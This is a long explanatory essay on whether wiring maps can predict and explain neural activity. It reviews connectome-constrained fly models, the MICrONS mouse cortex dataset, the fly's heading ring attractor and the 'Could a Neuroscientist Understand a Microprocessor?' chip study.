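In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, and trained the model to fill in the unknown properties of its neurons. This part of the visual system consists of similar columns repeated across the eye, so they assembled the wiring of 64 cell types from local maps and copied it across 721 columns. The resulting model had 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

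The synapse counts set the relative strengths of connections between any two cell types. The team assumed that all neurons of a type have the same resting voltage and response time, and that every synapse from one given type to another has the same strength. These assumptions left 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million without the connectome.

The team found the 734 numbers by training the network on video clips to estimate how each part of the image was moving. A small extra network, the decoder, computed the motion from the activity of the simulated neurons. The decoder received their activity from only a single instant, so any comparison between moments had to happen within the fly network. The training used no recordings from real neurons.

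The team trained 50 versions from the same wiring, which ended up with different parameters, and compared the ten that performed best with published experiments. Researchers already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to brightening or to dimming. The median prediction of the ten networks was right for all 32, and the single best network was right for 30. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells respond to particular directions of motion and that the cells feeding into them don't.

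Lappalainen and colleagues then tested the model with parts of the method left out. With the full wiring but random values for the unknown properties, the model still accurately predicted cells' responses to brightening and dimming, but it predicted their responses to the direction of motion poorly. Whether a cell prefers light or dark seems to depend largely on the connections and their signs. Detecting direction requires comparing signals from different places at different times, and the wiring doesn't show how quickly neurons respond. Predictions were also poor when the model was trained on motion using only which cell types connect, without the detailed wiring.

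The training task specifies the problem that the system solves, which is Marr's first level of explanation. Decades of experiments had already established what that problem was for the motion circuit. A modeller with the connectome of a less familiar region would have to guess what to train the network on, and a wrong guess could produce a network that performs its task well but doesn't work the way the real region does.

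It is also hard to show that a model's advantage comes from the exact wiring. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, re-examined this with the visual model's software. Early in training, a network with the fly's wiring seemed to make much smaller errors than a random network. But the comparison was unfair, because both networks started from settings trained on the fly's wiring and the random one matched that wiring only in overall counts. Dhiman's stricter control rewires the network but keeps each neuron's number of connections. The feeding model's shuffling test was also a weak control, because it scrambled connection strengths across the whole brain. It shows that the model needs something in the real pattern, but not how much of the detail.

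### Why the fly models did better

| | Worm's head | Fly's feeding circuit | Fly's motion circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of signs | Gene expression | Transmitters predicted by software | Transmitters and receptors |
| Source of neuron properties | Common assumptions | Earlier studies | Training on a task |
| Numbers adjusted | Overall scale only | 1 | 734 |
| What the model had to predict | Size of the response in every measured pair | Whether a motor neuron fires | Preference for light or dark, and for direction |
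| Result | Worse than guessing the average | 101 of 106 cell types | All 32 known types, and direction in T4 and T5 |

The fly models were mostly tested on yes-or-no predictions, whereas the worm model was tested on the size of thousands of responses. The worm's wiring also gave some indication of which pairs of neurons would respond strongly. Shiu and colleagues don't expect their fly model to get absolute firing rates right, so it might well have failed a test like the worm's.

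The fly circuits were also well suited to prediction. The feeding circuit runs from taste neurons to motor neurons within the mapped volume, and a strong stimulus drives it from one end. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* analyses the fly's wiring and finds that activity divides into small groups of neurons, and that stimulating one group has little effect outside it. If this holds in living flies, a crude model's mistakes about the rest of the brain would do little harm to its predictions about feeding. But only perturbation experiments can show how far signals spread, and other analyses of the wiring have found short paths between almost any two neurons.

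Neither success is much evidence that wiring can predict activity the brain generates by itself, such as a change in mood or a decision to start walking. The feeding model can't produce any such activity, because its neurons don't fire without a stimulus.

### How many recordings would fill the gaps?

Recordings might supply any properties of neurons that the wiring leaves unknown. In the toy circuit, if τ is known, one recording and a connectome are enough to find the gain, g. Suppose that τ is 10 milliseconds and activity falls to 37% of its starting level in 50 milliseconds. Then gw must be 0.8. The recording alone can't distinguish a gain of 1 with a w of 0.8 from a gain of 2 with a w of 0.4, but if the connectome gives a w of 0.4, the gain must be 2.

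Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, found that recordings from far fewer than 1,000 neurons can be enough to predict the activity of a 1,000-neuron network, even if every neuron's gain is unknown. They simulated a "teacher" network to stand in for the brain and gave a "student" network the same connections but not the teacher's gains or other neuron properties. They then trained the student to match the activity of a small sample of the teacher's neurons and checked its predictions for the others.

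The student predicted the unrecorded neurons well above chance. The number of recordings it needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe the whole network's activity, and not on the number of neurons in the network. Without the teacher's connections, the student failed to predict the unrecorded neurons, even after training on the recorded ones.

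For example, if the activity of all 1,000 neurons is always some mixture of three patterns, recording a handful of them can be enough to track how the mixture changes over time. The wiring limits what the unrecorded neurons can be doing, because together they must give the recorded ones the input that produces their observed activity. Many individual gains may remain uncertain, but the errors can partly cancel out. The theory can also help identify which neurons would be most informative to record next.

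Two of the teachers used real fly connectomes, from the larva's movement circuit and the adult's sense of direction, but their activity was still simulated. The student also had a perfect map and the right equations, and nobody has either for a living brain. Randi and colleagues similarly fitted the strengths and signs of the worm's known connections to measured responses, but their model still agreed poorly with the data. Extra recordings can fill in a missing gain, but if the student cannot represent neuropeptides, fitting may distort its gains to compensate. An animal's neural activity may also have far fewer dimensions during one simple task than in ordinary life, so a model fitted to the task could fail outside it.

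### The simulated fly of 2026

In early March 2026, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems posted a video in which a simulated brain appeared to control a simulated fly's behaviour. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company said it had connected a complete emulation of the fly's brain to a virtual body and produced several behaviours. Its chief executive then seemed to confirm on X that the company had "uploaded" a fruit fly, and the posts drew millions of views.

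Eon Systems afterwards published a technical account that describes a combination of existing models. The brain is the spiking model of Shiu and colleagues, whose paper lists Eon Systems as the present address of one team member. Vision comes from the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a fly.

Joining these models is useful engineering, but the combined model has all their gaps. The brain model still has no neuromodulators and no activity of its own. The connection to the legs is an even bigger problem, because FlyWire covers only the brain and the neurons that move a fly's legs are in its nerve cord. Something other than that connectome must turn the brain model's output into coordinated steps. A good walking controller can make a body look lifelike whatever brain model is attached to it.

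In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) deliberately used the wrong brain to model a walking fly. They took a network based on the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with no legs, and trained an artificial neural network to convert the worm network's activity into the walking of an adult fly. If a worm's wiring can appear to drive a walking fly, then realistic walking is very weak evidence that a model has captured the fly's own brain. eLife's assessment calls the work valuable.

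Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, also objected to the March announcement. It argued that viral posts bypass the checks that science depends on, and called for careful definitions of emulation and agreed measures of success. The feeding experiments suggest possible measures. The company could shuffle the connections in its brain model to see whether the behaviour disappears. It could also silence one cell type at a time in the simulation and check whether living flies without those cells fail in the same way.

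## What is gained by combining recordings with a wiring map?

The worm and fly models took their wiring from some animals and were tested against experiments on others. If researchers record a piece of brain before mapping it, they get the activity and the wiring of the same cells. In 1979 Francis Crick gave the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons as an example of asking for the impossible. The MICrONS Consortium (2025) presents what it calls a first draft of such a dataset in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*.

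So far, that draft has mainly yielded a statistical rule about which neurons connect. Research on the fruit fly's sense of direction has come much closer to a mechanism, using far fewer neurons and with recordings and wiring maps that came from different flies.

### Finding the same cell twice

The MICrONS data come from one mouse. It stood on a treadmill with its head fixed and watched videos for about 84 minutes in each of 14 sessions, while a microscope filmed the calcium signals of its neurons. The sessions covered an estimated 75,909 excitatory neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) and three neighbouring visual areas. Another laboratory then cut the same tissue into nearly 28,000 slices for electron microscopy. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses.

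Preparing and cutting the tissue distorts it, so a cell's position in the calcium films doesn't directly give its position in the electron microscope images. Experts therefore marked 2,934 landmarks visible in both, mostly cell bodies and the branching points of blood vessels. Software used them to calculate how to warp one set of images onto the other. Afterwards, the landmarks were still off by an average of 3.8 micrometres, which is small compared with the 22 micrometres or so between neighbouring neurons in mouse cortex.

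Experts then used the aligned images to match 15,439 neurons by hand. As a check, the consortium compared the responses of neurons that people had matched independently in several sessions. Responses attributed to the same neuron resembled each other more than those of adjacent neurons did. Automatic matching covers more cells but makes more mistakes. When the consortium kept only the matches on which two automatic methods agreed, it had 29,620 neurons, and 89% of the matches agreed with those made by hand. A wrong match combines one neuron's wiring with another's activity, which will usually hide a real relationship between wiring and activity.

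### Slow films of fast signals

The mouse's neurons contained GCaMP6s, a slow version of the calcium sensor. If the sensor's glow halves every half second and a neuron fires twice, 100 milliseconds apart, 87% of the first flash remains when the second begins.

The microscope also must divide its time between depths. In similar scans of other mice, described in the companion study below, it returned to each cell 6.3 times a second, or about every 160 milliseconds. A spike can cross a synapse and help trigger another within a few milliseconds, so both spikes would usually fall between two visits. The films can show that two neurons respond to the same scene, but not that a spike in one caused a spike in the other. The consortium acknowledges that recording single spikes from tens of thousands of neurons at once remains out of reach.

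The 14 sessions recorded 115,372 cell bodies, counting repeats, or about 8,200 per session, so most pairs among the 75,909 neurons were never recorded in the same session. Inhibitory neurons are missing from the recordings because only excitatory ones carried the sensor.

### Few axons are complete

Proofreaders and their software had made more than a million corrections by September 2024. But the automatic reconstruction follows dendrites much better than thin axons, and only a small share of the neurons have a proofread axon.

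| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| All neurons in the volume | About 120,000 |
| Excitatory neurons with recorded activity | 75,909 |
| Matched by hand between films and wiring | 15,439 |
| Axon proofread to some extent | 1,433 |
| Used as senders in the main study of wiring and responses | 148 |
| Of these, proofread along all branches of the axon | 84 |

An axon typically needs between 100 and 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 extension edits a week. At 500 edits per axon and 500 edits a week, proofreading the axons of the roughly 84,000 neurons that have been separated in the larger part of the volume would take about 1,700 person-years. The smaller part, about a third of the slices, has not been proofread, according to MICrONS's data page. Work on the larger part continues, and MICrONS's *Data Release notes for the Cubic Millimeter (MM^3) Dataset* list further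 axon extensions for 250 cells.

How much proofreading an analysis needs depends on the question. MICrONS's *Proofreading and Data Quality* classifies the outputs of an unproofread axon as unusable. If proofreaders have removed the wrong pieces but not added the missing ones, the connections are usable but could be highly biased, because the reconstructed axon may reach only some of its targets.

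The combined data include a well-proofread V1 neuron with 1,412 output synapses. Of these, 1,053 lead to a cell with a known cell body and 365 to a cell with matched recordings, so researchers know the activity of the receiving cell for about a quarter of the neuron's outputs. Inputs are harder to trace. Most synapses on a neuron's dendrites are easy to assign to that neuron, but the axons that form them are mostly unproofread fragments. This makes it difficult to explain a neuron's response from the signals it receives, which an account of the mechanism would have to do.

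### Do similar neurons connect more often?

*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey et al., 2025) tested whether neurons that respond alike are more likely to share a synapse. It measured similarity by signal correlation, the correlation between two neurons' responses to the same videos, averaged over half-second intervals.

An axon can only connect to dendrites it passes. If neurons with similar responses simply lie near each other, they will connect more often even if each axon forms synapses at random along its path. To separate these possibilities, Ding and colleagues compared three groups for each sending neuron:

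- neurons that received a synapse from it
- neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of its axon but received no synapse
- neurons in the same region whose dendrites never came that close

Average signal correlation was highest in the first group and lowest in the third. Axons therefore tended to run near the dendrites of similar neurons, and among the neurons they passed, they were more likely to connect to the similar ones. Both results held within V1, within the neighbouring areas, and for connections between them in either direction.

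Measuring signal correlation well requires many videos, but only six ten-second clips were repeated ten times in each session. Ding and colleagues therefore used a "digital twin", an artificial neural network trained to predict each recorded neuron's response to a video. The twin builds on the model in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, whose shared part was trained on recordings of other mice. The team ran the twin on 250 new clips and correlated the predicted responses. They could also compare neurons from different sessions, because the twin predicted every neuron's response to the same clips.

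A model could make neurons look more alike than they are, so the team checked the twin's correlations in three other mice. These correlations matched a benchmark from 30 repeated clips better than direct measurements from only six clips did. The main findings in the MICrONS mouse also held when the team used that mouse's recordings instead of the twin. The team trained the twin only on activity, so the wiring data could not have influenced its correlations.

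The twin also separates what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Axons ran farther alongside dendrites of neurons that were similar in either respect. But among neurons already within reach, only a similar preference for visual features generally made a synapse more likely. A plausible explanation is that growing axons first reach the right area, and the brain then keeps or strengthens synapses between neurons with similar preferences. The data come from one moment in the animal's life, though, so they don't show this happening.

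### How strong is the rule?

The relationship between synapse size and signal correlation is real but weak for any single pair. Ding and colleagues report a correlation of 0.032 across 6,608 connected pairs. If this is an ordinary correlation, signal correlation accounts for only 0.1% of the variation in synapse size. With this many pairs, a correlation of 0.032 would have a P value of about 0.009, but the figure legend gives 4 × 10⁻²¹, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.12. The two numbers may come from different calculations, since the team's regression also included the number of synapses. Even a correlation of 0.12 would account for only 1.4% of the variation.

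Within V1, there was on average about one synapse for every 0.9 millimetres of dendrite lying within 5 micrometres of an axon. Most close approaches therefore form no synapse, even between neurons that respond similarly, so nobody could confidently predict from two neurons' responses whether they connect.

A weak bias can still matter when a neuron has thousands of synapses. Ding and colleagues trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images of handwritten digits, and it developed a similarly weak tendency for similar units to connect. Removing connections between similar units reduced accuracy more than removing random connections of the same strength. No one has done the equivalent experiment in the mouse, so this result shows only that such a bias can be useful.

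The direction of cause is also unclear. Neurons that respond alike may form more synapses with each other, or a synapse may make the receiving neuron respond more like the sender. A single synapse among thousands probably has little effect, but both neurons may belong to a group whose members excite one another. Ding and colleagues found some evidence for such groups. In three of the four types of projection they tested, neurons that received input from the same cell responded more alike than the pairwise rule predicted.

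The MICrONS data did not reproduce a finding from earlier studies, that neurons in the upper layers of V1 connect more often if they prefer lines of the same tilt. Connected neurons there did have similar preferences, but so did unconnected ones. The team thinks this part of V1 contains many neurons with the same preference, which would hide the effect.

### What the block cuts off

The tissue measured 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres in the living animal, or about 0.2% of the mouse's brain. It contains parts of four visual areas, but no complete area. The thalamus, which relays signals from the eye, and the areas that control movement lie outside the block. Axons from these places may enter the block, but the films don't show their parent cells' activity. Axons that leave the block can be traced only as far as the cut surface.

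Missing branches are a problem even inside the block. In the 84 most thoroughly proofread neurons, the proofreader could no longer follow the branch at 43% of a typical neuron's axon endings, not counting those at the edge of the dataset. For dendrites, the figure was 1%. So some pairs counted as unconnected probably share a synapse. Ding and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate conservative, because it puts some connected pairs in the comparison groups.

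They also treated pairs of neurons from their single mouse as independent samples. Thousands of pairs can make the result precise for that animal, but they can't show how much the rule varies between mice.

Some animals have circuits small enough to map almost completely. The MICrONS Consortium cites work by Wanner and colleagues, who recorded responses to odours in part of a zebrafish's olfactory bulb and then reconstructed nearly all of its 1,003 neurons. The circuit's 18,483 connections helped explain how it makes the responses to different odours less alike. The fly's heading circuit is smaller still, and researchers had a theory of how it might work before they saw its wiring.

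### How a ring can store a direction

In the 1990s, theorists proposed the ring attractor to explain how mammals keep track of which way they face. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* names Skaggs and Zhang among those who developed the idea. In the model, neurons are arranged in a circle, and each responds most strongly to a different heading. Activity is high in a few neighbouring neurons and low elsewhere, and the position of this bump of activity represents the animal's heading.

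*Coordination through Inhibition* explains which connections the ring needs:

1. Neurons with similar preferred headings excite one another. This keeps the bump alive when there is nothing to see.
2. Active neurons also cause inhibition around the whole ring. This stops the bump from spreading.
3. Two further sets of neurons receive the bump's activity and send it back to the ring slightly displaced, one set clockwise and the other counterclockwise. When the animal turns, one set becomes more active than the other and pushes the bump around the ring.

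When the turn ends, the two sets balance again and the bump stays in its new place, which represents the old heading plus the turn. Small errors build up in the dark, but a familiar landmark can pull the bump back to the right position.

Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, put this into equations. In their model, the effect of neuron k on neuron j is proportional to

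W = J_I + J_E cos(θ_j − θ_k) + v sin(θ_j − θ_k)

where θ is each neuron's preferred heading, J_E sets the strength of local excitation, J_I is negative and provides the broad inhibition, and v is how fast the animal is turning. Suppose that J_E is 4, J_I is −2 and the animal is still. A neuron then has an effect of +2 on itself, +0.8 on a neuron 45° away, −2 on one 90° away, and −6 on the one opposite.

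The sine term moves the bump. Adding it to the cosine gives another cosine of nearly the same height, with its peak shifted by an angle whose tangent is v/J_E. If v is 0.4, the peak shifts by 5.7°. Each active neuron now excites its neighbors on one side more than those on the other, so the bump moves toward that side. Faster turning increases the shift and makes the bump move faster.

### Finding the ring in a fly

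In the fly, compass neurons, also called EPG neurons, track heading. They meet in the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped structure in the middle of the brain, and neighbouring neurons prefer neighbouring headings. A microscope can therefore show the bump moving around an actual ring. Researchers filmed these neurons with calcium imaging while a fly walked on a floating ball. The bump followed the fly's turns, even in darkness, and stayed in place when the fly stopped. Calcium imaging is fast enough for this because a heading lasts much longer than a spike.

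The wiring also matched what theorists had proposed before anyone had seen the circuit. Noorman and colleagues describe two groups of "shift neurons" that respond to both heading and turning speed. These neurons receive input from the compass neurons and project back to them.

Imaging and wiring alone would not show whether the fly uses the bump. Researchers have shifted the bump with optogenetics and with a chemical. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* describes an experiment in which injected ATP briefly stimulated a group of shift neurons called PEN1, which carried an added gene that made them respond to ATP. The bump jumped to a new place. Without the added gene, injections rarely had this effect.

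The team looked at trials in which the bump had been stable beforehand, suggesting that the fly was walking steadily in one direction. Shortly after a jump, the fly typically turned. If the bump had jumped clockwise, the fly usually turned right, which moves the bump counterclockwise. In 40% of trials, the turn brought the bump back to where it had been before the jump.

The fly had not changed direction before the bump jumped, so its turn apparently corrected an error that existed only in the bump. Shift neurons may have other targets, so the injection might have affected steering by another route. But the direction of the turn depended on which way the bump had moved, which a general disturbance would not easily explain.

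### Why the fly was easier

The size of the circuit helped, and so did the question. Heading is a single number, which experimenters can measure directly and compare with the position of the bump. No comparable number describes what a neuron in the mouse's visual cortex should be doing while the animal watches a film. Fly researchers also knew from the theory what to look for in the wiring, whereas Ding and colleagues were looking for a general tendency among thousands of connections. Fly researchers could also move the bump and see what the fly did.

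The MICrONS Consortium points out another advantage of flies. A fly cell type often consists of just a few neurons with similar functions in every animal, so researchers can map one fly and record from another. In a mammal, a single cell type includes a huge number of neurons, which generally respond best to different stimuli. A mouse neuron's type therefore doesn't reveal which images it responds to, and researchers have to record its activity and map its wiring in the same brain.

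### What remains unsettled in the fly

The main puzzle is that the fly's ring seems to have too few neurons to hold the bump steady at every position. A ring with infinitely many neurons could hold the bump anywhere, like a marble in a smooth circular groove. Theorists expected a ring with only a few neurons to act like a groove with dips. The bump would drift into the nearest dip whenever the fly stopped, fail to follow slow turns, and move unevenly during fast ones. Noorman and colleagues looked for these signs in flies walking in the dark. Several flies showed none of them, though accuracy varied from fly to fly.

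They then showed mathematically that a small ring can be perfectly smooth if the local excitation has exactly the right strength. A ring of N neurons has N − 3 such strengths. A six-neuron model is smooth when the strength, J_E, is 12, 4 or 2.4, but the dips return at 6 or 3. Small tuning errors and noise disrupt a small ring more than a large one.

No one yet knows how a fly would reach and keep such precise values. The connectome can't easily show whether it does, because synapse counts are too rough a measure of connection strength to distinguish a 4 from a 3. The wiring is much better evidence for the ring's general design than for this explanation of its accuracy.

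In *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits*, the modellers assumed that the circuit was a ring attractor and used software to find connection strengths that made it work as one. This shows that the wiring can support a ring attractor, but it isn't independent evidence that the fly has those connection strengths.

Circuits with the same basic design can also be wired differently. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the heading circuits of the fruit fly and the locust, which differ in their pattern of inhibition. Both models worked as ring attractors, but the fly model responded faster to turns and the locust model tolerated more noise.

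It is harder to test whether mammals use the mechanism that theorists first devised for them. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* notes that their heading neurons are spread over several brain regions, and *Online learning for orientation estimation during translation* states that nobody has established the detailed wiring between them.

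## Would complete data at full resolution be enough?

Fly researchers understood the heading circuit partly because they knew from a theory what to look for. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used a computer chip to test whether enough data could make up for not having a theory. They had every connection and every signal, and they already knew how the chip worked.

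### From a broken radio to a video game chip

The idea comes from *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), in which the biologist Yuri Lazebnik followed his old maths teacher's advice to try a method on a problem with a known solution. He imagined biologists repairing a transistor radio. They would sort its hundred or so parts by shape and colour, then remove them one at a time. One laboratory would find that the music stops without a long metal object, and name it the Most Important Component. Another would find that some radios need a piece of graphite instead, and the two would argue until someone noticed a switch that determines which part is needed.

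The biologists could replace a burnt part because it looks different. They would probably fail if several adjustable parts were out of tune, since neither a part's appearance nor its connections show how it is set. Lazebnik thinks engineers do better because their circuit diagrams are a precise language that gives each part's key values.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells the story with neuroscientists. They film a computer's heat, measure its voltages and examine machines damaged with a hammer. They learn that the display needs the video card, but they don't learn how the computer works.

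Jonas and Kording carried out a real version of the thought experiment on the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and the Atari games console. An earlier project had dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the chip under a microscope, and traced the connections of 3,510 transistors, which act as electrical switches. The photographs missed one layer, so the project completed the map by inferring another 1,018 transistors from the circuit's layout, using knowledge of how such chips are built.

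A simulator based on the map calculated the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. The chip's three "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, each run for ten seconds. The games ran without a player because the simulator was too slow and had no joystick.

An engineering student can explain how such a chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. To add two numbers, it sends them from registers, which store one byte each, to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard neuroscience methods would lead towards this description.

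### What the wiring showed

They first used an algorithm that groups transistors with similar connections, much as researchers sort neurons into types. In the area around three registers, one group contained transistors that store information in step with the chip's clock. Two others consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controlled how the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip.

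All these transistors are physically the same type, so the groups reflect their places in the circuit, which is useful information about their roles. But the algorithm did not label the groups, and someone who already understood the circuit had to recognise the inverters.

### The "Donkey Kong transistor"

To imitate brain lesions, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

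| Result of disabling one transistor | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three games started | 1,565 | 45% |
| One game failed | 186 | 5% |
| Two games failed | 200 | 6% |
| All three games failed | 1,560 | 44% |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them must be slightly off.

Some transistors stopped only Donkey Kong when they failed, but no part of the chip is specific to a game. Suppose a faulty transistor makes an adder carry a 1 when it shouldn't, and only Donkey Kong does an affected sum before its first frame. Donkey Kong then can't start, even though the transistor helps with addition in any program that adds. The same fault might also stop a fourth game, and it might make Pitfall fail a minute after it starts.

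The 1,565 transistors that had no effect when disabled are just as easy to misinterpret. A transistor that Pitfall needed only when the player jumps would look unnecessary in this test. So would either of two transistors that can replace each other, because the other would still be working. Neuro4ML, a course on neuroscience and machine learning, therefore suggests disabling several at once.

### Activity that looked like a brain's

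Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike and compared the spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels, as some neurons do, but none of the five they present has a direct role in setting brightness. This is probably because the games go through stages that differ in both brightness and activity. If a program counts down lines while it draws a bright sky, for example, the counting transistors will seem to respond to bright pixels.

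In a sample of 64 of the chip's transistors, most pairs were barely correlated, yet large groups switched together much more often than independent transistors would. Recordings from neurons show the same pattern. Researchers often hope to use this pattern to learn how neurons interact, but in the chip it came from very simple interactions.

Next, they added up the transistor switching within small regions of the chip and smoothed the result, to imitate a local field potential or, more loosely, a BOLD signal. Different regions had different rhythms, and signal strength fell with frequency roughly as it does in brains. Some neuroscientists think such rhythms help brain regions communicate, but in the chip they are by-products of repeated computation.

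The regional signals also served for a test of Granger causality, a common way of looking for influence between brain areas. It asks whether the past of region X helps to predict region Y better than Y's own past does. With 20 past values of each, the model is

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + a₂₀Y(t−20) + b₁X(t−1) + … + b₂₀X(t−20) + error

If the X terms clearly reduce the error in predicting Y, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. The results were partly right. The accumulator in the table is the register that holds arithmetic results.

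| Granger causality | Known truth |
|---|---|
| The registers influence the accumulator | Correct |
| The instruction decoder influences the status bits | Correct |
| Two parts of the decoder influence each other in Donkey Kong | Wrong: they work independently |
| The accumulator does not influence the registers in Pitfall | Wrong: it does |

A shared cause can easily produce a false link between two regions. If a clock signal reaches region X slightly before region Y, activity in X will predict activity in Y without affecting it. Jonas and Kording used a version of the method that takes the other measured regions into account, but that version can't correct for a signal from outside the measured regions.

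Finally, they described the activity of all 3,510 transistors as mixtures of six shared patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern followed the chip's clock, another followed the opposite phase of the clock, and a third tracked whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. These are real features of the chip, but they show only when steps happen and which way data move, not what the chip is computing. Without the list of known signals, it would have been hard to tell which of the six patterns mattered.

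### A perfect simulation without an explanation

The chip's wiring was enough for a perfect simulation because the modellers knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. Nobody knows this for most neurons, which is why so much of the worm and fly models was assumed or fitted. The chip simulation therefore doesn't show that a connectome would be enough to simulate a brain.

Even a perfect simulation didn't explain the chip. It could show what happened when a particular transistor failed, but not why. Someone with an explanation can predict some of these results without running the experiment. For example, if a fault stops the adder from carrying a 1 out of its lowest four bits, anyone who understands binary addition can predict that 15 + 1 will give 0, while 16 + 1 will still give 17.

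Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, tried to make this difference precise. Under their definition, people have reverse-engineered a system if they have a short description from which they can identify the smallest set of changes that would produce a desired new behaviour. A stored copy of the whole simulation is too long to qualify. The definition also rules out brute-force search, which soon becomes impractical anyway. With 3,510 transistors, there are about 6.2 million pairs to try and 7.2 billion groups of three.

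Gurushankar and Grover also proved that, under certain assumptions, no single procedure can solve this problem for every possible system, even with complete knowledge of each part and connection. A particular system may still be explainable, and they give examples of simple networks for which the task is possible.

### Did the study use the methods fairly?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop in 2015, some listeners called it an attack on a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University agreed with the general point in Communications of the ACM, but argued that one group's failure doesn't mean a whole field would fail after decades of developing specialised tools and theories.

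That seems fair, and Jonas and Kording call their own use of the methods naive. They applied each method to the same three games, whereas a laboratory that found a transistor that only Donkey Kong needed would probably try a fourth. The study can't show how far a field would get through many rounds of experiments, but it does show that some common inferences are unsafe, such as concluding that a part exists to do something because it is necessary for it.

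Another weakness is that the team recorded only the start of three games, so the recordings miss much of what the chip can do. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling transistors would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single operation. For example, comparing a program that only adds with one that only copies bytes might well have led them to the adder. They used full game programs because neuroscientists can't write a program for an animal's brain to run.

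NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that the study also left out stimulation. An experimenter who controls the inputs to a small circuit can work out what it does. If a circuit with two inputs outputs a 1 only when both inputs are 1, it is an AND gate. After identifying the gates, the experimenter could identify adders and then larger modules.

This reply is probably the most useful, because it suggests a method that could succeed on the chip, though only if the experimenter can isolate each module. An adder for two bytes and an incoming carry has 17 input bits, or 131,072 combinations, which a computer could test quickly. If the test circuit also included three one-byte registers, there would be about 2.2 trillion combinations of inputs and stored values. NeuWrite West concedes that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or even whether the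 brain has a hierarchy like the chip's.

Valiant (2018), in *Towards Identifying the Systems-Level Primitives of Cortex by In-Circuit Testing*, proposes a similar approach for the brain. Experimenters would stimulate two sets of neurons, A and B, in a timed sequence, then stimulate A alone and record whether B now responds. No sights, sounds or behaviour would complicate the result. The aim is to find basic operations that groups of neurons perform, at a level between single cells and behaviour.

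### Is a chip a fair stand-in for a brain?

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". A small team designed the chip to exact specifications, while evolution shaped the brain. The chip can run any program without changing its circuits, whereas a brain's connections change as it learns. Brains also vary in how they respond to the same situation, and some of their circuits can take over when others fail.

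The separation of program and circuit matters most for the lesion experiment. There is no reason for a general-purpose chip to contain a part for one game, but evolution or learning may well devote part of a brain to one kind of task. For instance, silencing area MT impaired monkeys' judgement of motion. Lesions may therefore reveal more about function in a brain than they did in the chip.

Brain damage also tends to change behaviour by degrees. NeuWrite West describes an experiment in which researchers used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in larval zebrafish. Some lesions made the fish swim less vigorously, while damage to an area thought to be important for swimming made them swim more often. Changes like these give more clues than whether a game starts. Part of the contrast comes from how Jonas and Kording scored their experiment, since they didn't check whether the games that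 started had the wrong colours or missing figures.

Most of the other differences make the brain harder to study than a processor. Random variation hides small effects, backup circuits hide the importance of damaged ones, and changing connections make a wiring map outdated. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, and their results don't measure how often the same methods mislead neuroscientists. But they found brain-like rhythms and tuning in a processor, where the usual interpretations of those patterns are false, so finding the same patterns in a brain isn't enough to show that those interpretations are correct.

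### Later work on the same chip

In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) returned to the chip to ask the narrower question of whether a computer can learn to tell from recordings which transistors affect which. They first determined the true effects by changing the state of one transistor at a time and seeing which others changed within the next half-cycle of the clock.

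These experiments showed that the wiring alone reveals little about which transistors influence others at a given moment. Disturbing one transistor changed no others, even though it was wired to them. Disturbing another affected many transistors at one point in a game but only a few, or almost none, at two earlier points.

True links were also rare. In one stretch of activity, only about 300 of the 36,000 possible pairs were linked. If a method found 270 of them but also wrongly flagged 5% of the unconnected pairs, it would produce about 1,785 false links, and only 13% of the links it reported would be real.

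Wang and Kording trained a neural network on recordings of pairs drawn from half of the chip's transistors, giving it the correct answer for each pair, and tested it on the other half. They scored it by average precision, which is 1 if a method ranks every true link above every false one. Because links are so rare here, random guessing scores close to 0.01.

| Game | Trained network | Granger causality | Correlation |
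|---|---|---|---|
| Donkey Kong | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Pitfall | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
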